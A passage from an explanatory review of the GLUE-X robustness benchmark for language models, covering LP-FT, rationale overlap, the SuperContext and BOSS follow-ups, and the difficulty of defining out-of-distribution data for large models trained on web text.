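Yang and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with two other ways of adapting a model to a task. Linear probing trains only a small output layer, the head, and leaves the rest of the model frozen. LP-FT does linear probing first and then fine-tuning. They report that LP-FT slightly improves out-of-distribution performance.

The idea comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On ten image benchmarks, fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy than linear probing on ID data (85 per cent against 83) but a lower one on OOD data (59 per cent against 66). LP-FT did better than both, scoring 1 point higher than fine-tuning alone on ID data and 10 points higher on OOD data.

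Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a simplified network that multiplies an input *x* by a matrix *B* to get its features, then multiplies the features by a head *v* to get a prediction. Fine-tuning usually starts with a good *B* from pre-training and a random *v*, so the early predictions are bad and training changes both parts at once to correct them. The updates to *B* depend on the training inputs and change the features of similar inputs, but an input that points in a direction absent from the training data keeps its old features. The head adapts to the new features, so it handles the unfamiliar input badly. LP-FT avoids most of this by starting with a head that linear probing has already trained. The predictions are then nearly right from the start, so *B* changes little. In their experiments, features moved 10 to 100 times less under LP-FT than under ordinary fine-tuning.

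This argument about image models could also apply to language models. They too have features from broad pre-training, and researchers usually fine-tune them with a new, randomly initialized head, so it was reasonable to expect the same result on GLUE-X.

The evidence from Yang and colleagues is thin, however. They tested one model, RoBERTa-base, on one task, MNLI, and showed the scores in a bar chart without numbers or error bars. LP-FT scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on OOD data, but the difference is so small that a second training run might reverse it. Linear probing alone did badly on both ID and OOD data, which differs from the result on images. They suggest this is because language tasks are more complex.

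A simpler explanation is that MNLI does not meet the conditions that Kumar and colleagues set. They expected linear probing to do better than full fine-tuning only when the pre-trained features already suit the task and the shift is large. RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in missing words, which does little to make it encode whether one sentence implies another in a form that a single layer can read. The low ID score of linear probing suggests that it doesn't. One of MNLI's three OOD sets also involves almost no shift. The image result is not universal either. Wenzel and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better on most image tasks when they used all the training data, and that training only the head helped on 40 per cent of tasks when they had ten examples per class.

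*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives better support for LP-FT in language models and derives a second reason why it protects features. Linear probing makes the weights of the head grow, since larger weights make correct predictions more confident. In their approximation, part of the change in a model's outputs grows with the square of those weights, while the change in its features grows only in proportion to them. A model with larger head weights can therefore adjust its outputs a lot while changing its features little. Tomihari and Sato report that experiments with a language model on several datasets agree with this analysis. They also found that larger head weights can make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, though rescaling the outputs afterwards corrects this.

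### Do robust models rely on the same words as people?

Finally, Yang and colleagues looked at which words models rely on. They hid a word or short phrase and measured how far the model's score for the correct label fell. In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", hiding "bad" should lower the score far more than hiding "movie" if the model relies on relevant words. They averaged the effect over several texts containing the same phrase, because a single review often has many clues and hiding one may not change the score.

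They then compared the important words with the words people marked as reasons. For sentiment, two annotators marked a sample of 6,000 reviews each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. For inference, they used e-SNLI, an existing version of SNLI with human explanations. Rationale overlap is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that people also marked) and recall (the share of people's words that the model also used).

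On sentiment, RoBERTa-large has the lowest overlap of all 19 models (11.45), even though its OOD score is among the best. This is the paper's main evidence that a robust model does not have to rely on the same words as people. But on inference, the same model has the second-highest overlap (34.89). ELECTRA-large, the most robust model overall, ranks second in overlap on sentiment (20.23) and fourth on inference.

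Across all the models, the relation between overlap and the OOD score also differs between the two tasks. On sentiment, there is almost no relation if GPT-2, an outlier, is excluded. On inference, the correlation between overlap and the OOD score on MNLI is about +0.69, so models that agree more with people tend to be more robust. This result is tentative because the inference overlaps span only 30.93 to 34.98, but it goes against the general claim.

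Yang and colleagues also say that small models overlap with people more than large ones do, but their results only partly support this. ELECTRA-small has the highest sentiment overlap, 20.54. However, the large version overlaps more than the base version in five of the seven model families, on both sentiment and inference.

The low sentiment scores may result as much from the method as from the models. RoBERTa-large's precision is 7.93 and its recall is 27.88, which implies that the method selected about three and a half times as many words as people marked. The paper does not give the cut-off for counting a word as important, and a stricter one could change the ranking. It also gives no score for words chosen at random, which would match people's choices more often in e-SNLI's short sentences than in long reviews. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 11.45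 and 34.89 reflects a difference in how RoBERTa-large handles the two tasks.

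## How later research used and judged GLUE-X

The main later use of GLUE-X was a follow-up study in which its own authors ran its tests on large language models. Other groups have tended to cite the benchmark without running it. The most detailed criticism came with BOSS, a rival benchmark whose creators argued that tests of this kind are too easy. Large models then made the approach harder to apply, because their developers rarely disclose the training text, and without it nobody can tell which test data is new to a model.

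### Adding a small model's answers to a large model's prompt

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), six of whom had also worked on GLUE-X, tested a method called SuperContext in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-large on each GLUE task and used it to label every test item. They then added its label and confidence to the prompt of a larger model, which gave the final answer. ELECTRA-large had learned the task from many labelled examples, while the larger model had been trained on text from far more domains, so each might correct the other's mistakes.

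They tried this with ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on samples of up to 3,000 items from each test set.

| Average OOD score | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| Large model with 16 examples in the prompt | 72.28 | 58.54 |
| ELECTRA-large alone | 79.86 | 76.84 |
| SuperContext (best version) | 80.05 | 79.08 |

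ELECTRA-large has two scores because the samples differed. The averages give equal weight to each of 15 test sets, while GLUE-X gives equal weight to each of eight tasks, so they are not comparable with the averages in GLUE-X.

SuperContext raised ChatGPT's score by 13 points, but almost all of that gain came from ELECTRA-large's answers. ChatGPT overrode only 3.02 per cent of them, and 57.88 per cent of its changes corrected a mistake, for a net gain of at most half a point. When the researchers left ELECTRA-large's confidence out of the prompt, the combined scores on seven of the eight tasks matched ELECTRA-large's own to two decimal places, apparently because ChatGPT just repeated its labels.

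Llama 2's larger gain, 2.24 points over ELECTRA-large alone, comes entirely from MRPC. On MRPC, ELECTRA-large scored 37.59 on the Llama 2 sample, compared with 63.60 on the ChatGPT sample and 69.96 in the GLUE-X paper, so the low baseline looks like an anomaly. Across the other seven tasks, Llama 2 did not improve on ELECTRA-large.

The study also helps explain why ELECTRA-large scored much lower on GLUE-X's out-of-distribution tests for MNLI than on MNLI itself. The GLUE-X paper reports an average of 76.94 on the three test sets, compared with an in-distribution score of 89.29. Yang and colleagues left out one of the three sets, SICK, and the model averaged 87.30 on the other two. If the two averages are comparable, the model got only about 56 per cent of SICK right, and SICK accounts for nearly all of the drop. SICK's labels seem to follow a different definition of contradiction from MNLI's.

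### The complaint that the tests are too easy

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test sets. None of the BOSS researchers worked on GLUE-X, although Lifan Yuan had earlier written a paper with two people who did. They name GLUE-X as related work and object that its authors chose datasets mainly for popularity. A popular test set may resemble the training data so closely that it is hardly OOD, or the shift may be so mild that fragile models look robust.

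Their own rule has three parts. First, the training dataset must be large and varied. Second, the test sets must come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training data and from one another. They measured differences in meaning with SimCSE, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and compared the average list for each dataset. Third, they preferred test sets that caused the largest drops in performance when they trained T5-large on the training dataset and tested it on the candidates.

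For sentiment, they trained on Amazon reviews. T5-large scored about as well on IMDb (92.69) and Yelp (89.25) as on Amazon's own test data (90.94), so they rejected IMDb and Yelp. They kept film-review sentences (75.16), tweets (49.90) and DynaSent (47.38), which includes sentences people wrote to fool a model.

Several of GLUE-X's choices would fail this rule:

- **IMDb, as a test for SST-2.** Both consist of film reviews, and their similarity score of 84.62 out of 100 is among the highest for any pair of sentiment datasets.
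- **Amazon, Yelp and Flipkart together.** Yuan and colleagues class both Amazon and Yelp as product reviews and allow one dataset per source, so at most one of the three could stay.
- **MNLI-mismatched.** They excluded it as too similar to the rest of MNLI.
- **SNLI, as a test for MNLI.** They dropped it for similarity, and T5-large lost only 2.1 points on it.
- **The training data for CoLA, STS-B, RTE and MRPC.** Each has fewer than 10,000 examples, and for sentiment Yuan and colleagues required 10,000 per label.

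The complaint is fair for sentiment and two of the three MNLI tests, but much less convincing for CoLA and MRPC, where even ELECTRA-large lost 36 and 23 points respectively.

Mismatched labels can cause a large drop just as unfamiliar text can, so choosing test sets by the size of the drop would favour SICK for the same mismatch that makes it a doubtful test. Four of BOSS's five tasks also include a test set that people or programs designed to make models fail, so BOSS is further than GLUE-X from measuring how models handle ordinary text from a new source.

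### What BOSS found

Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to make models more robust. EDA makes random edits to the training texts, and FreeLB adds small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent the words. Focal loss gives hard examples more weight, label smoothing discourages overconfidence, and an ensemble method is meant to steer the model away from known biases. FreeLB did best, beating plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 OOD sets and raising the average over all 15 by 0.9 points. Focal loss beat it on 8 but lowered the average by 0.4 points. The ensemble lowered scores on every dataset they tried it on except the tweets. Yuan and colleagues did not test LP-FT, which helped slightly in GLUE-X, but gains this small are consistent with that result.

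They also tested models at many points during training, with different model sizes and amounts of data. GLUE-X includes only the best checkpoint from each training run, so it could not show how OOD scores develop. On most tasks, OOD scores rose with ID scores. On inference, they first fell and then rose, perhaps because models pick up shortcuts such as word overlap before they learn the task properly. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the researchers removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines, and because all the scores on ANLI, one of the three inference tests, lie between about 28 and 38 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. On one toxicity test, which the researchers made by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments, OOD scores fell as ID scores rose.

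The best-known comparison is between small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones. The table shows results for GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) when prompted with examples from the training dataset. Each OOD figure is the average across three test sets.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | GPT-3, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | GPT-3, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
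| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better on in-distribution data and that large models are better on most out-of-distribution datasets. The second claim holds for GPT-3, which did better on 9 of the 15 out-of-distribution datasets, but not for GPT-3.5, which did better on 7.

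The comparison also favours the large models. Yuan and colleagues picked the test sets partly because a fine-tuned model had done badly on them, and for four of the five tasks they reused that model's scores in the comparison. They did not use the GPT models' scores to pick test sets. On GLUE-X, whose test sets were not selected for difficulty, ELECTRA-large beat GPT-3.5 by 7.7 points. The two benchmarks therefore give opposite results on which kind of model handles new data better, and how the test sets were chosen may explain much of the difference.

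### What is out of distribution for a large model?

Unlike fine-tuned models, ChatGPT and similar models have no known training set for each task. They learned from huge collections of web text, which may include GLUE and the GLUE-X test sets, along with their labels. A high score could therefore come from memorization, and a small drop from ID to OOD data might only mean that the model had seen both during training.

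In February 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues wrote in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* that GLUE-X could not test ChatGPT's out-of-distribution robustness, because ChatGPT might have trained on all of GLUE. Five of them also co-wrote GLUE-X. Later that year, several of the same researchers ran GPT-3.5 on GLUE-X anyway, for SuperContext and for the published GLUE-X paper. In the GLUE-X paper, Yang and colleagues advised readers to treat the scores with caution.

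Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on two other datasets instead of GLUE-X. Both were released in 2022, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT's F1 score was 60.6 on 331 Flipkart reviews, level with a much smaller model. On 100 medical cases from DDXPlus, which has 50 possible diagnoses, it scored 20.2, compared with 4.0 for guessing. Wang and colleagues called the datasets "out-of-example" because they were not in ChatGPT's training data, but acknowledged that it might have trained on similar ones. Flipkart later became part of GLUE-X, but models trained on web text from after its release may have seen it.

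Yuan and colleagues reached the same view about BOSS. They wrote that a distribution shift over time is the only kind anyone can confirm for large models, and called for test data released after a model's training cutoff.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), four of whom were also GLUE-X authors, add synthetic data as another option in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, a survey presented at the EMNLP conference, but say that there is still no strict definition of OOD for large models. The survey cites GLUE-X, including the gap between people and the best model, as evidence that medium-sized models are risky to deploy in fields such as medicine and finance. But it describes linear probing as better than full fine-tuning on OOD data, which is the opposite of what GLUE-X found on MNLI.

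Later researchers have handled the problem in different ways. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are OOD for the models it covers. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, uses SST-2 sentences rewritten in unusual styles, for instance with "doth" in place of "do". A model is unlikely to have been trained on the rewritten sentences, but it may still have memorized the originals and their labels.

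Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, cite GLUE-X on the need to test models with unseen data, but their own test alters existing multiple-choice questions. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct, so a model that has memorized the original answer can no longer choose it. They tested 16 models on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 57 per cent on MMLU and 50 per cent on the private set, each in its original language. The newest reasoning models did much better than older ones. On MMLU in English, DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 17 per cent of its accuracy and GPT-3.5 lost 86 per cent.

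The authors take the larger fall on MMLU as a sign that models had seen its questions, though the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. They also report larger falls in the original language than in translation, which would fit memorization, but their averages show the reverse. On MMLU, the fall was 56.9 per cent in the original English and 58.4 per cent in the Spanish translation. On the private set, it was 49.8 per cent in the original Spanish and 50.2 per cent in the English translation. Their method cannot be applied directly to GLUE-X, because its tasks have fixed labels and no answer options to replace. Keeping a test set private would work for any task, but GLUE-X's data is public.

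### Citations and upkeep

Several surveys describe GLUE-X without adding new results. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), whose authors include Linyi Yang and Jindong Wang from the GLUE-X team, calls it a "novel attempt" at a unified benchmark and also lists BOSS. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists both and credits GLUE-X with 16 evaluation datasets, counting SICK and Twitter twice. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) presents BOSS as a notable effort to build a harder and broader test.

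Yang and colleagues wanted GLUE-X to be "a continuously maintained project" and set up a website with a leaderboard. It is unclear whether the leaderboard still accepts results. In November 2025, the front page of the code repository run by Zhang and colleagues listed no scores and still gave the 2022 preprint, rather than the published paper, as the work to cite. Two general web searches found no GLUE-X scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, but two searches are too few to rule them out.
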